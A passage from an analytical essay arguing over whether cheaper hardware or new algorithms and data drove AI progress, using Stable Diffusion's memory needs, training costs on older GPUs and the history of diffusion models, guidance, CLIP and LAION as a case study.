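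The claim that better algorithms result from more compute therefore seems partly right. Cheaper chips made experiments easier and gave people a reason to attempt them, but many of the experiments that succeeded were affordable years earlier. The claim also changes the original argument. If chips bring new abilities by helping people find better algorithms, then the date a new ability arrives depends on how long it takes to find them, which in chess was up to ten years.

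### Three possible futures

MIT FutureTech uses the history it presents to consider what might happen when spending can no longer grow so fast. If training costs kept growing at their current rate, a leading model would cost more to train by 2040 than the whole world economy produces, so this growth has to end before then unless AI speeds up the economy enormously.

In the first future, AI powerful enough to do that needs only a few more tenfold increases in spending, which investors fund before seeing a return. In the second, such AI is further off, but better models earn enough to keep investment rising at a more moderate pace, and progress remains faster than chips alone would allow. In the third, larger models stop paying for themselves, and developers have to wait for better hardware, perhaps for decades, as Shannon's generation did.

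At recent rates, chip performance per dollar takes six to nine years to grow tenfold, so the third future would be very slow by current standards. But this forecast leaves out software. If researchers keep finding methods that cut the required compute severalfold each year, capabilities could continue to improve quickly on a fixed budget. They would improve as slowly as forecast only if software progress slowed too, which is more likely if new algorithms depend on ever larger experiments.

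## Whether older hardware could have run and trained Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion's developers published the model, its size and the chip time they used to train it. Anyone can use those figures to work out which earlier chips could have run and trained the model, and how long before its release those chips were available.

### The release of August 2022

Robin Rombach of the CompVis research group, now at LMU Munich, and Patrick Esser of the video-software company Runway led the work on Stable Diffusion. The start-up Stability AI supplied the computers. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* offered the model to researchers in August 2022, when more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day with it. The public release followed on 22 August. Someone had leaked an older version on the message board 4chan less than a week before, according to The Decoder's *DALL-E 2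 open-source alternative Stable Diffusion is now available* (2022).

Other programs could already turn a description into a convincing picture, but the best known, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, ran only on OpenAI's computers. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, wrote that the crucial difference was that Stability AI had "released the whole thing". Anyone could download the model, a file of about 4.2 GB, run it on their own graphics card and change how it worked. Within a week people had built a graphical interface and written instructions for running it on Apple's M1 computers, and one user was developing a Photoshop plugin. Others used the model to turn crude drawings into finished paintings.

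Hobbyists had made rougher pictures at home before August 2022, but that month counts as the start of home image generation because Stable Diffusion combined good pictures, a free download and modest hardware requirements. The date therefore depends partly on a company's decision to publish the model.

### From a sentence to a picture

A diffusion model learns by looking at training images that a program has covered with random noise and predicting what the noise was. To make a new image, it starts from noise alone and removes it in repeated steps. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers* (2022), a guide from the company that hosts the model, describes how Stable Diffusion does this:

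1. **Text encoder.** A network called CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, converts the description into a table of 77 × 768 numbers. The table has room for 77 words or pieces of words, with 768 numbers for each. CompVis used the CLIP encoder as it was, without training it further.
2. **Noise.** The program fills a 64 × 64 grid with random numbers, four at each position. The same random numbers and the same description always give the same picture.
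3. **Denoising.** A network called a U-Net looks at the grid, the text table and the number of the current step, and predicts the noise in the grid. A short formula, the scheduler, then uses this prediction to produce a slightly cleaner grid. The program repeats this about 50 times.
4. **Decoder.** Another network expands the finished grid into a picture of 512 × 512 pixels. This happens only once.

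Each denoising step requires two predictions, one using the description and one using an empty description. The program combines them like this:

noise to remove = prediction without text + 7.5 × (prediction with text − prediction without text)

Multiplying the difference by 7.5 makes the picture follow the description more closely but somewhat reduces variety. Calculating the difference takes two predictions per step, so 50 steps need 100 predictions, which make up nearly all of the computation. Taking fewer steps saves time but makes the picture worse. When Hugging Face cut the number of steps to 15, a picture of an astronaut on a horse kept the same composition, but the suit and the horse were deformed.

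### Why compressed images suit a home card

Stable Diffusion runs diffusion on compressed images, a method called latent diffusion. An autoencoder, which is a pair of networks, is trained to compress the images and restore them. A 512 × 512 pixel image, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, contains 786,432 numbers. Its compressed version contains 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384, which is 48 times fewer.

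Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) proposed running diffusion on compressed images in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They pointed out that most of the data in a digital image describes detail that people can barely see. A diffusion model that works on pixels has to process all of this detail at every step. An autoencoder can remove it once, before diffusion starts, and add back detail that looks the same after diffusion ends.

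Rombach and colleagues tested how much compression was best by training models that shrank each side of the image by a factor of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, each on a single A100. The models with factors of 1 and 2 learned slowly, and at 32 the autoencoder threw away too much. Factors from 4 to 16 worked well. The researchers scored the models by FID, which compares a large set of generated images with real ones and is lower when the two are more alike. After two million training steps, the model with a factor of 8, which Stable Diffusion also uses, had an FID 38 points lower than the model with a factor of 1, which worked directly on pixels.

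Processing 48 times fewer numbers does not make the model 48 times faster, because a developer can use some of the saved computation for a network that does more work at each position. In a test on filling in missing parts of pictures, latent diffusion with a downsampling factor of 4 trained 2.7 times as fast as pixel diffusion with the same number of parameters, and generated 512 × 512 images almost five times as fast.

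Latent diffusion also gave good results with smaller networks. GLIDE, a pixel-based model from OpenAI, had 6 billion parameters and an FID of 12.24 on a standard set of captions. A latent diffusion model with 1.45 billion parameters scored 12.63. At 16 bits each, GLIDE's weights would take up 12 GB of memory, more than the 11 GB on the best gaming cards of 2017 and 2018. The latent diffusion model's weights would take up 2.9 GB.

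Rombach and colleagues designed the method because computing power was scarce. Training the best pixel-based models took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on one V100, which few research groups could afford. The new algorithm achieved gains that would otherwise have required better hardware.

### How much memory the model needs

CompVis' *README from CompViz/stable-diffusion* lists 860 million parameters for the U-Net and 123 million for the text encoder. The autoencoder adds about 84 million, for a total of 1.07 billion. At 32 bits per parameter, the weights occupy 4.3 GB, which matches the size of the file Willison described. At 16 bits, they occupy 2.1 GB.

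The program also needs room for intermediate results and for a classifier that blocks unwanted images. How much room depends on how carefully someone has written it, and the requirement fell quickly after the launch:

| Source | Version of the software | Video memory |
|---|---|---|
| CompVis | Original code | At least 10 GB |
| Stability AI | Launch to researchers | Under 10 GB |
| Stability AI | Public release | 6.9 GB |
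| Lambda Labs | 32-bit, autumn 2022 | 7.7 GB |
| Lambda Labs | 16-bit, autumn 2022 | 4.5 GB |
| Hugging Face | 16-bit with sliced attention | 3.2 GB |

The 6.9 GB figure comes from Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, and Lambda Labs (2022), a company that rents out GPUs, measured the two from autumn 2022. Hugging Face's *Memory and speed* describes the last saving, sliced attention. Attention is the part of the U-Net that compares every position in the grid with every other. A 64 × 64 grid has 4,096 positions and therefore 16.8 million pairs, and the network makes eight such sets of comparisons for each of the two predictions. At 16 bits each, the results take up about 0.5 GB, and the program may hold more than one copy. Sliced attention works through the comparisons a piece at a time, so the program never has to store all the results at once. It makes generation only about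 10% slower.

A reply to wass-grass, in *GPU specs to run the model*, described an early memory-saving version that ran in about 4 GB but took four times as long. By October 2022, users could run the model in less than 4 GB with almost no slowdown. The memory requirement had fallen by two thirds in about two months, on the same chips and with the same trained model.

Based on the launch figure, PC Gamer's *Upcoming AI image generator will run on an RTX 3080* named a 10 GB card from 2020 as suitable. But the GTX 1080 Ti had 11 GB in 2017, enough even for the original code, and the GTX 1080 had 8 GB in 2016, enough for the public release. Nvidia sold the 12 GB GTX Titan X for $999 in 2015 and the first GTX Titan, with 6 GB, for the same price in 2013. Six gigabytes is enough for the 16-bit version, even on a card that cannot calculate at 16 bits, because the card can store the weights at 16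 bits and convert them as it calculates.

### What cards people owned

A $999 graphics card on the market is of little use to a home user who owns a cheaper one. The best public record of which cards people owned is the monthly survey by Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. Tom's Hardware's *Steam Hardware Survey Shows Big Bump in AMD CPU Popularity* warns that Valve, which runs Steam, does not explain how it picks participants and gives no margin of error. Small monthly changes may therefore mean nothing, but differences over five years are large enough to be useful.

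In June 2017, about 31% of the PCs in the *Steam Hardware Survey* had 1 GB of video memory, 25% had 2 GB, 11% had 4 GB and just over 4.5% had 8 GB (Mujtaba, 2017). The most common modern card was the GTX 1060, at 6.3%. It launched at $250, or $200 for a slower model with 3 GB instead of 6 GB (Notebookcheck, *The GTX 1060 is finally more popular than the GTX 750 Ti*). The 8 GB cards were less common, with the GTX 1070 at 3.6% and the GTX 1080 at 1.7% (TechPowerUp, 2017).

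The June survey is safer to use than those from later that year because Valve found that it had overcounted customers of internet cafés in Asia from about August 2017, which distorted the figures for graphics cards. GameSpot's *Steam Hardware Survey Breakdown And Analysis (September 2017)* (2017) still gives 2 GB as the most common amount of video memory in September.

For July 2022, the month before the release, MeinMMO's *Hardware survey on Steam shows the most popular processors and graphics cards* (2022) lists every card with a share above 1%. Adding up the Nvidia cards on that list by memory size, and using Mujtaba's figures for 2017, gives a rough picture of who could have run the model:

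| Memory required | Share of Steam PCs, June 2017 | Share of Steam PCs, July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 GB (public release) | About 4.5% | At least 18% |
| 3.2 GB (by October 2022) | 15% to 22% | 47% to 54% |

The shares are ranges because the survey did not distinguish the two memory sizes of the GTX 1060. The 2022 shares are slightly too low because they leave out rarer cards and all AMD cards, which Stable Diffusion did not officially support at first.

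The share of PCs that could run the public release of Stable Diffusion grew about fourfold over five years as people bought new cards. Better software raised the share that could run the model from about 18% to about half in the two months after launch. Many of the cards that became able to run it were old or cheap. The three most common cards in July 2022 were the GTX 1060, GTX 1650 and GTX 1050 Ti, all from generations before the RTX 30 series.

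Newer hardware did help. Tom's Hardware calculated that RTX 30 cards made up 20% of the cards surveyed in July 2022, up from 16% in March. PC Gamer's *Nvidia GPUs continue to dominate according to Steam's latest hardware survey* (2022) reports a further jump in August and attributes it to falling prices. Someone who thinks hardware determines the pace of progress could argue that home image generation needed a large audience, and that the audience was much larger in 2022 than in 2017.

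However, the potential audience in 2017 was still sizable. Mujtaba reports that Steam had over 125 million active accounts. If each account corresponded to one PC and the survey was representative, about 5.6 million PCs (4.5%) had 8 GB cards. The true number was probably lower, because some people have several accounts or share a computer. Even a tenth of that estimate would be more than 50 times the 10,000 people who tested Stable Diffusion before its launch.

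### How long a picture takes

Lambda Labs timed the generation of one 512 × 512 image on several cards in autumn 2022. At 16-bit precision, the times ranged from 3.74 seconds on an A100, a data-centre chip costing $10,000 or more, to 5.59 seconds on an RTX 3080, which had launched at $699. Generating a single image is too little work to keep all of an A100's circuits busy. When each card generated as many images at once as its memory allowed, the A100 produced 2.5 times as many per minute as the RTX 3080. This larger advantage matters to a company serving thousands of customers but doesn't help someone generating one image at a time.

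Lambda Labs did not test any card from before 2018, but its results allow an estimate. Using 16-bit numbers cut the time by about 40% on cards of the RTX 3080's generation, so the same image took about 9.3 seconds at 32 bits. If time is inversely proportional to peak 32-bit speed, older cards would have taken these times:

| Card | Year | Peak 32-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
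| RTX 3080 | 2020 | 29.8 | 9 seconds (5.6 at 16 bits) |
| GTX 1080 Ti | 2017 | 11.3 | 25 seconds |
| GTX 1080 | 2016 | 8.9 | 31 seconds |
| GTX 1060 | 2016 | 4.4 | 63 seconds |
| GTX 580 | 2010 | 1.6 | 3 minutes |

These estimates ignore differences in memory speed and in how well the software suits each chip. They may slightly understate the older cards' speed, because the RTX 3080's peak speed overstates its real advantage over older designs. The largest version of the GTX 580 had 3 GB of memory, just short of the 3.2 GB that the most memory-efficient software of 2022 needed, so someone would have had to reduce the program's memory use further.

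Tom's Hardware's *Stable Diffusion Benchmarks*, a later test of 45 cards, left out Nvidia's GTX cards because they were "very slow" in a brief trial. That fits the table, since GTX cards lack the tensor cores that RTX cards can use at 16-bit precision. But 25 seconds is slow only to people used to waiting a few seconds, and a PC owner in 2017 would have been amazed to get a picture of any scene they asked for in that time.

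Tom's Hardware found that the RTX 4070, released in 2023, was only 12% faster than the RTX 2080 Ti, released in 2018. A buyer with $999 could therefore have owned a card capable of generating images in seconds almost four years before Stable Diffusion appeared.

A computer without a suitable graphics card could also have run Stable Diffusion, but slowly. Lambda Labs found that CPUs were 10 to 100 times slower than GPUs, which means roughly one to nine minutes per image.

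### The training bill

Training a model takes much more computation than running it, so training could have been the real obstacle. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists 150,000 GPU-hours of training on A100s with 40 GB of memory. The developers used 256 of these chips at once, so the run would have taken about 24 days.

The launch announcement suggests a much higher figure. It describes training on a cluster of 4,000 A100s over a month, which would be nearly 3 million chip-hours if the whole cluster was used throughout. But a remark by Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, supports the model card. Willison quotes him as saying that the company's next models were using as much computing power every 36 hours as Stable Diffusion had used in total. If those models were training on the full cluster, 36 hours would be 144,000 chip-hours, which is close to the model card's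 figure.

At the $4 or so that Amazon charged for an hour on an A100, 150,000 hours cost $600,000. At the A100's 16-bit peak speed and 30% utilisation, the run comes to:

150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

This figure is probably too high. The model card's figures for its four versions add up to 1.13 million training steps on 512 × 512 images, with 2,048 images in each step, so the U-Net processed about 2.3 billion images (many of them more than once). The U-Net uses roughly 0.7 trillion FLOP to make one prediction and about three times as much to train on one image, for a total of about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Adding the early steps on smaller images and the compression of every image keeps the total below 10²². By this estimate, the chips ran at only about 5% of their peak speed. The estimates below use the higher figure, so they understate how well older hardware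 would have performed.

### The same run on older chips

The next table gives calculations for hypothetical training runs, assuming that training takes 5 × 10²² FLOP and that every chip runs at 30% utilisation. The prices are the approximate or launch prices given earlier and exclude servers, cables, buildings and electricity. For the GTX 580, the range runs from Epoch AI's assumed price of $300 a card to the launch price of $499.

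| Chip | Year | Peak speed used (trillion FLOP/s) | Years on one chip | Chips for a three-month run | Price of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 17 | 70 | $0.7–1 million |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 43 | 170 | $1.7 million |
| GTX 1080 Ti | 2017 | 11.3 | 470 | 1,900 | $1.3 million |
| P100 | 2016 | 21 | 250 | 1,000 | $5.8 million |
| GTX 580 | 2010 | 1.6 | 3,400 | 13,500 | $4–7 million |

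A company could also have rented the chips. Amazon began offering V100s in late 2017 for about $3 an hour each, and the run would have taken about 375,000 chip-hours, costing $1.1 million. Chip progress between 2017 and 2022 therefore cut the rental bill only by about half. A start-up that could find $600,000 in 2022 could probably have found $1.1 million in 2017 if its investors had believed the project would work.

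The academic researchers could not have paid either bill. Training took the equivalent of about 15,600 days on one V100, at least 15 times what the best pixel-based models had taken, and a run of this size became possible mainly because someone else agreed to pay for it. CompVis thanks Stability AI for a "generous compute donation", and in LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022), the group's leader, Björn Ommer, credits the extra computing power and training examples with making the model one of the most powerful of its kind.

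Old gaming cards would have been the hardest to train on. The GTX 580s in the table would have used about 7 million kWh, worth $430,000 at 6 cents per kWh, compared with around 40,000 kWh for the A100s. Memory would have been a bigger problem than electricity. Training the U-Net by the usual method takes about 14 GB before counting intermediate results, which also take a lot of memory. Each A100 had 40 GB and worked on only four images at a time. A V100 with 32 GB could have handled one or two images, and the 16 GB version would have had barely enough memory. With 11 GB or less per card, engineers would have had to split the model among several cards. A single copy would have needed at least five GTX 580s.

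Cards that share a model also have to exchange data constantly. In a three-month run on 13,500 GTX 580s, each training step would last about six seconds. With 2,048 images per step, each image would have its own group of six or seven cards. At the end of the step, all the groups have to average their corrections to the model's 860 million weights, and each group's corrections take up 3.4 GB at 32 bits. Each group would need a connection of around 10 gigabits a second to do this in time. Supercomputers had networks that fast in 2012, but ordinary office networks were about a tenth as fast.

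In Epoch AI's simulation of GTX 580 clusters, runs 2,000 times larger were possible, which suggests that engineers could have solved such problems. But the simulated models were much bigger, which makes them easier to spread over many cards. Reaching 30% utilisation would also have been hard in 2012, when researchers had to write much of their own software for training neural networks on GPUs.

The cost estimate also covers only the successful training run. Developing such a model takes many attempts, and the comparison of six compression factors was only one of many experiments behind latent diffusion. Developers usually do most of their testing on small models, so the experiments need not cost more than the final run. But if a team had used ten times as much computation on failed runs as on the successful one, renting V100s for the whole project would have cost about $12 million, and running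 it on 13,500 GTX 580s would have taken almost three years. A well-funded company could have done either, though it would have needed a strong reason to continue after the first few failures.

### When hardware stopped being the obstacle

Hardware ruled out home image generation in 2006. The GeForce 8800 GTX, Nvidia's top gaming card that year and one of the first that people could program for general calculations, had 768 MB of memory, about a third of what Stable Diffusion's weights need at 16 bits. Training the model on such cards would have taken about 15,000 card-years.

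From about 2010 to 2015, the obstacles were cost and inconvenience. A company could have trained the model with several million dollars and a lot of engineering. Enthusiasts with a $999 card could have run it, but most other owners of gaming PCs could not have.

By 2017 the remaining hardware obstacles were small. Training would have cost around $1 million, and the finished model would have generated an image in about half a minute on graphics cards that perhaps millions of people already owned. Later hardware progress made image generation faster, the audience larger and experiments cheaper. The compression tests would have taken about 2.5 times as long on a V100 as they took Rombach and colleagues on an A100, which would have slowed the research but not prevented it.

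Affordable hardware therefore preceded Stable Diffusion by about five years, or longer for people willing to pay more. This lag is shorter than the roughly ten years between chess hardware and chess software, but too long to fit the claim that abilities arrive soon after the chips they need. The calculation assumes that a team in 2017 had the finished design, a text encoder as good as CLIP and billions of captioned images, none of which existed yet.

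## Whether the algorithms and data were ready before 2022

A team that set out to build Stable Diffusion in 2017 would have had adequate chips but few of the methods and little of the data. Most of what the program needed appeared between June 2020 and March 2022:

| Date | Ingredient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Generative adversarial networks (GANs) | The first realistic images from a neural network |
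| March 2015 | Diffusion models | Generating images by removing noise in steps |
| June 2020 | DDPM, an improved diffusion model | Pictures as good as those from GANs |
| October 2020 | DDIM, a faster sampler | Dozens of steps per picture instead of 1,000 |
| January 2021 | CLIP | A way to score how well a picture fits a text |
| 2021 | Guidance | Pictures that match their category or description |
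| August 2021 | LAION-400M | 400 million captioned images, free to use |
| December 2021 | Latent diffusion | Smaller and faster diffusion models |
| March 2022 | LAION-5B | More than 5 billion captioned images |

If hardware sets the pace, researchers should have found each of these advances soon after they had enough computing power to test it. Several of the papers report how much computation the work took, so this prediction can be checked.

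### GANs and the first diffusion model

A GAN consists of two networks that compete during training. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. A trained GAN makes an image in a single pass, which is fast. But Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* describes a common failure, in which a GAN trained on photographs of many animals generates only dogs.

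In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues borrowed an idea from the physics of how ink spreads through water. They added noise to training images in up to 1,000 small steps and trained a network to reverse each step. When a step adds only a little noise, its reversal has a simple mathematical form, so the network has to predict only an average and a spread for each pixel.

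On handwritten digits, the new method scored 317 bits on a statistical measure of fit, close to a GAN's 325. Photographs were harder, and Sohl-Dickstein told Quanta Magazine that he would squint at a coloured blob and think it looked like a truck. Generating one image also took 1,000 passes through the network, compared with one for a GAN, and few researchers took an interest.

### Why good diffusion models took five more years

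Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) were the first to generate high-quality images with diffusion, in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Their model, DDPM, reached an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, beating most published results of any kind.

They changed what the network predicts and how training scores its errors. Earlier diffusion models predicted the average of the slightly cleaner image, and a formula derived from probability theory gave some steps more weight than others. In DDPM the network predicts the noise, and every step counts equally:

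training error = average of (actual noise − predicted noise)²

Ho and colleagues tested the changes separately. Predicting the noise under the old weighting gave an FID of 13.51, no better than the old method's 13.22. Equal weighting with the old prediction made training unstable. Only combining the two changes gave 3.17. The old weighting heavily emphasized removing noise too faint to see, while equal weighting shifts training toward the harder task of cleaning up very noisy images.

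The version that made far better pictures had a slightly worse statistical fit, at 3.75 bits per value compared with 3.70 (lower is better). Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had judged their models by this kind of measure, and anyone who did so would have had no reason to prefer that version.

Training the CIFAR-10 model took 10.6 hours on Google hardware that Ho and colleagues compare to eight V100s, or about 85 V100-hours. Amazon charged $3 an hour for a V100 in late 2017, so the training would have cost about $250 there.

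The same run would have been slow in 2015. A GTX Titan X, which cost $999 that year, had about one-nineteenth of a V100's peak 16-bit speed. At the same utilisation, one card would have needed about ten weeks, and eight cards more than a week. Trying 20 versions of the model would have taken the eight cards over five months, whereas Ho and colleagues' hardware could have finished in nine days. The real difference in speed was probably smaller, because simple diffusion programs use only 20% to 30% of a V100's peak speed.

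Slow hardware may therefore have delayed diffusion between 2015 and 2017, but it can't explain the further delay of two and a half years, because researchers already had enough computing power and were using it on GANs. BigGAN-deep, the leading GAN of 2018, took an estimated 128 to 256 V100-days to learn to make 256 × 256 images. Ho and colleagues' diffusion model of faces at that size took about 21.

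The field still lacked a connection between two lines of work. Quanta Magazine reports that Yang Song, a doctoral student at Stanford, published a similar denoising method with his adviser in 2019 without having heard of diffusion models. Sohl-Dickstein emailed him to point out the resemblance, and Ho combined the two approaches the next year. Ho also used network parts that other researchers had invented since the first diffusion paper, including self-attention (2017) and group normalisation (2018). Cheaper chips probably helped people develop some of those parts, so hardware may also have contributed indirectly. But the final step mostly required insight, and a student with a few thousand dollars could have taken it in 2018.

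### Fewer steps and better aim

DDPM was still slow. Generating a batch of 128 images at 256 × 256 took five minutes on hardware equal to eight V100s, or about 19 seconds of one V100's time per image.

DDIM, which Jiaming Song, Chenlin Meng and Stefano Ermon published in October 2020, made generation faster without retraining. DDPM adds fresh noise after each denoising step. DDIM leaves this out, so the starting noise fully determines the picture and the program can take much larger steps. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) used DDIM to cut the number of steps from 250 to 25, and the FID rose only from 4.59 to 5.44. Rombach and colleagues list the 25-step version as ten times as fast on an A100.

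A tenfold speedup equals six to nine years of chip progress at recent rates. Without samplers that need fewer steps, Stable Diffusion would have been tedious to use even on the graphics cards available in 2022. At 1,000 steps, an RTX 3080 would take almost two minutes per picture and a GTX 1080 Ti about eight.

Guidance improved the pictures themselves. In Dhariwal and Nichol's version, a separate classifier looks at the half-finished image and estimates how likely it is to belong to the requested category, such as "corgi". At every step the program shifts the image in the direction that makes the classifier more confident:

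guided prediction = predicted noise − s × noise level × direction that raises the classifier's confidence

The number s sets the strength of the guidance. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, guidance with s = 1 improved the FID from 10.94 to 4.59.

Dhariwal and Nichol's figures also allow a rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain. The unguided model reached 10.94 after about 2 million training steps. The guided model scored 12.21 after 250,000 steps and 7.95 after 500,000, so it matched the unguided model's score somewhere in between. Even counting the classifier's training, guidance reduced the compute needed for that score three- to sixfold. However, the two models are not quite equivalent, because guidance makes pictures less varied.

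The mathematics behind guidance was already six years old in 2021. In 2015, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues showed how to combine a diffusion model with a second source of information at each step, and used this to fill in a missing part of a photograph of bark. Diffusion models were too poor at the time for the method to produce good pictures.

Later in 2021 Ho and Tim Salimans replaced the classifier with the method that Stable Diffusion uses, which compares predictions made with and without the description. The method works for any caption, not just a fixed list of categories. In Rombach and colleagues' tests on captions, it improved one latent diffusion model's FID from 23.3 to 12.6.

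### Training costs of pixel and latent diffusion

The table compares models that generate 256 × 256 ImageNet pictures. Recall measures variety: it is the share of real images that resemble something the model can produce. The figures come from Dhariwal and Nichol and from Rombach and colleagues. Rombach and colleagues trained on A100s and converted their training time to V100 time by counting one A100 as 2.2 V100s.

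| Model | Training (V100-days) | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep (2018) | 128–256 | 6.95 | 0.28 |
| Pixel diffusion with guidance (2021) | 962 | 4.59 | 0.52 |
| Two-stage pixel diffusion with guidance (2021) | 359 | 3.94 | 0.53 |
| The same, with shorter training | 126 | 4.93 | 0.52 |
| Latent diffusion with guidance (2021) | 271, plus 29 for the autoencoder | 3.60 | 0.48 |

Latent diffusion scored better than the 962-V100-day pixel model with less than a third of the computation. But compression mattered less for training than this comparison suggests, because Dhariwal and Nichol had already found a design that needed less computation, in which one model makes a 64 × 64 picture and another enlarges it. This two-stage model took 359 V100-days, only a fifth more than latent diffusion and its autoencoder together.

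Compression probably saves more computation on larger pictures. At 512 × 512, the size that Stable Diffusion produces, the best two-stage pixel model took 1,914 V100-days to train, partly because its developers trained it for longer. The saving is also clearer when the models generate pictures. On an A100, with 250 steps and guidance, the single-stage pixel model took about 14 seconds per picture and the latent model took 2.5 seconds.

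The fourth row is evidence against the hardware argument. With no more training than BigGAN-deep, a diffusion model made better and much more varied pictures. It could draw a lone flamingo, or a tench (a fish people mostly photograph after catching it) without anyone holding it, while the GAN kept to the most common kinds of picture. Renting V100s for 126 days of chip time would have cost about $9,000 in late 2017, so someone who knew the method could have surpassed the best GAN before that GAN existed.

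### CLIP and the captioned images

None of the ImageNet models could follow a written description. To do that, a system has to learn how words relate to pictures from a great many captioned images.

OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021. It consists of an image network and a text network, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. During training, CLIP processed thousands of pictures and captions at a time and learned to match each picture with its caption. The trained networks convert a picture and a text into lists of numbers that are similar if the picture and text match.

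CLIP soon made it possible to guide older image generators with text. The Big Sleep, a program that appeared the same month, connected CLIP to BigGAN, a GAN from 2018. It generated a picture, used CLIP to score how well the picture fitted a description, adjusted the GAN's input numbers to raise the score, and repeated this many times. The results were strange and often ugly, but BigGAN needed no further training.

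Computing power was not the main reason CLIP appeared when it did. OpenAI trained the version that Stable Diffusion uses on 256 V100s in 12 days, which would have cost about $220,000 at 2017 rental prices. Most universities could not have afforded that, but a large company easily could.

Data was a bigger obstacle. In 2017 the standard collection of captioned pictures, Microsoft's COCO, had little more than 100,000 images. Yahoo had released 100 million Flickr photographs in 2014, but only about 15 million had usable English descriptions. The web had far more pictures with text, since many pages include a short description for people who cannot see the images, but most of these descriptions are poor or don't describe the picture at all.

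LAION, a group of volunteers, took links to pictures and their accompanying texts from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and kept the pairs that CLIP scored as a good match. This produced LAION-400M in August 2021 and LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion pairs, in March 2022. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B.

CLIP therefore contributed to Stable Diffusion twice, as the text encoder and as the filter for the training data. The encoder was replaceable, since Rombach and colleagues trained one from scratch for their first text-to-image model, and Google's Imagen used a language model trained only on text. The data would have been harder for a university group to replace. OpenAI and Google had their own collections of captioned images, but CompVis depended on LAION's, so it could not have trained a model of this kind much before late 2021.

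### Similar results from different methods

Several laboratories built good text-to-image systems at almost the same time. Some used diffusion, and others used autoregressive models, which predict the small pieces of a picture one after another, as a language model predicts words.

| System | Developer | Date | Method | FID on COCO captions | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | OpenAI | January 2021 | Autoregressive | About 28 | No |
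| CogView | Tsinghua University and Alibaba | May 2021 | Autoregressive | 27.1 | No |
| LAFITE | University and industry researchers | November 2021 | GAN | 26.9 | No |
| GLIDE | OpenAI | December 2021 | Diffusion | 12.2 | Yes |
| Latent diffusion | CompVis and Runway | December 2021 | Diffusion | 12.6 | Yes |
| Make-A-Scene | Meta | March 2022 | Autoregressive | 11.8 | Yes |
| DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | April 2022 | Diffusion | 10.4 | Yes |
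| Imagen | Google | May 2022 | Diffusion | 7.3 | Yes |
| Parti | Google | June 2022 | Autoregressive | 7.2 | Yes |

Only 18 months separate the first system from the last, and Google got nearly the same score with a diffusion model and an autoregressive one. Someone who thinks hardware sets the pace can argue that their theory predicts this. If no single method was essential, something all the laboratories shared must have determined the date, and cheap computation is an obvious candidate.

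However, the laboratories also had methods in common. All the systems scoring below 13 use guidance, which developers of autoregressive models copied from diffusion, and none of those scoring above 26 do. When Rombach and colleagues tested the same model with and without guidance, the scores differed by about 11 points, which is most of the gap between the two groups. Guidance, an idea from 2021, therefore explains much of the improvement during those 18 months.

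Many of the systems also shared training data or relied on CLIP. Imagen and Parti were both trained partly on LAION-400M. DALL-E 2 generates pictures from CLIP's numerical representation of an image, and LAFITE was trained using CLIP. LAFITE matched CogView with only 75 million parameters to CogView's 4 billion. Researchers also read each other's papers, and after OpenAI showed in January 2021 that a network could draw an armchair in the shape of an avocado, other laboratories had good reason to fund similar projects.

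New chips did not start this wave of systems. OpenAI trained the first DALL-E on 1,024 V100s with 16 GB of memory, a chip that Nvidia had launched in 2017. That many V100s would have cost around $10 million, so the project needed a well-funded laboratory. A growing willingness to spend probably helps explain why so many systems appeared together, but in the accounting identity that belongs under dollars spent, not cheaper computation.

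### Whether GANs would have got there anyway

In March 2023, researchers at Adobe and several universities provided some evidence that a bigger GAN could have done the same job as diffusion. Their billion-parameter GAN, GigaGAN, had an FID of 9.1 on COCO captions (lower is better), slightly better than DALL-E 2, and made a 512 × 512 picture in 0.13 seconds. Training took roughly 115,000 A100-hours, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion, so two very different methods reached similar quality with similar amounts of computation.

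Tests on ImageNet support the same conclusion. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) found that StyleGAN-XL, a GAN with 166 million parameters, was faster than a diffusion model with 675 million parameters and produced comparable results.

Hyun, Lee and Heo built GANs from Transformers in *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2026). Their largest model generates each image in a single pass and reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet after 60 epochs of training, compared with 3.45 for GigaGAN after 480 epochs. The best diffusion model in their comparison had a better FID of 1.35 but needs 500 passes per image.

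But these GANs depend on inventions that came after 2020. GigaGAN uses CLIP to process the text description and was trained on LAION's images. Hyun and colleagues train their GAN on images compressed by Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. They also add different amounts of noise to the generator's intermediate images, much as diffusion does, and train the discriminator to imitate a vision network from 2023.

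Making the networks bigger was not enough. When Hyun and colleagues simply enlarged their GAN, the first layers of the generator did almost nothing, and training often broke down. The added noise put the early layers to work. To keep training stable, they had to reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, in proportion to the network's width:

new learning rate = old learning rate × old width ÷ new width

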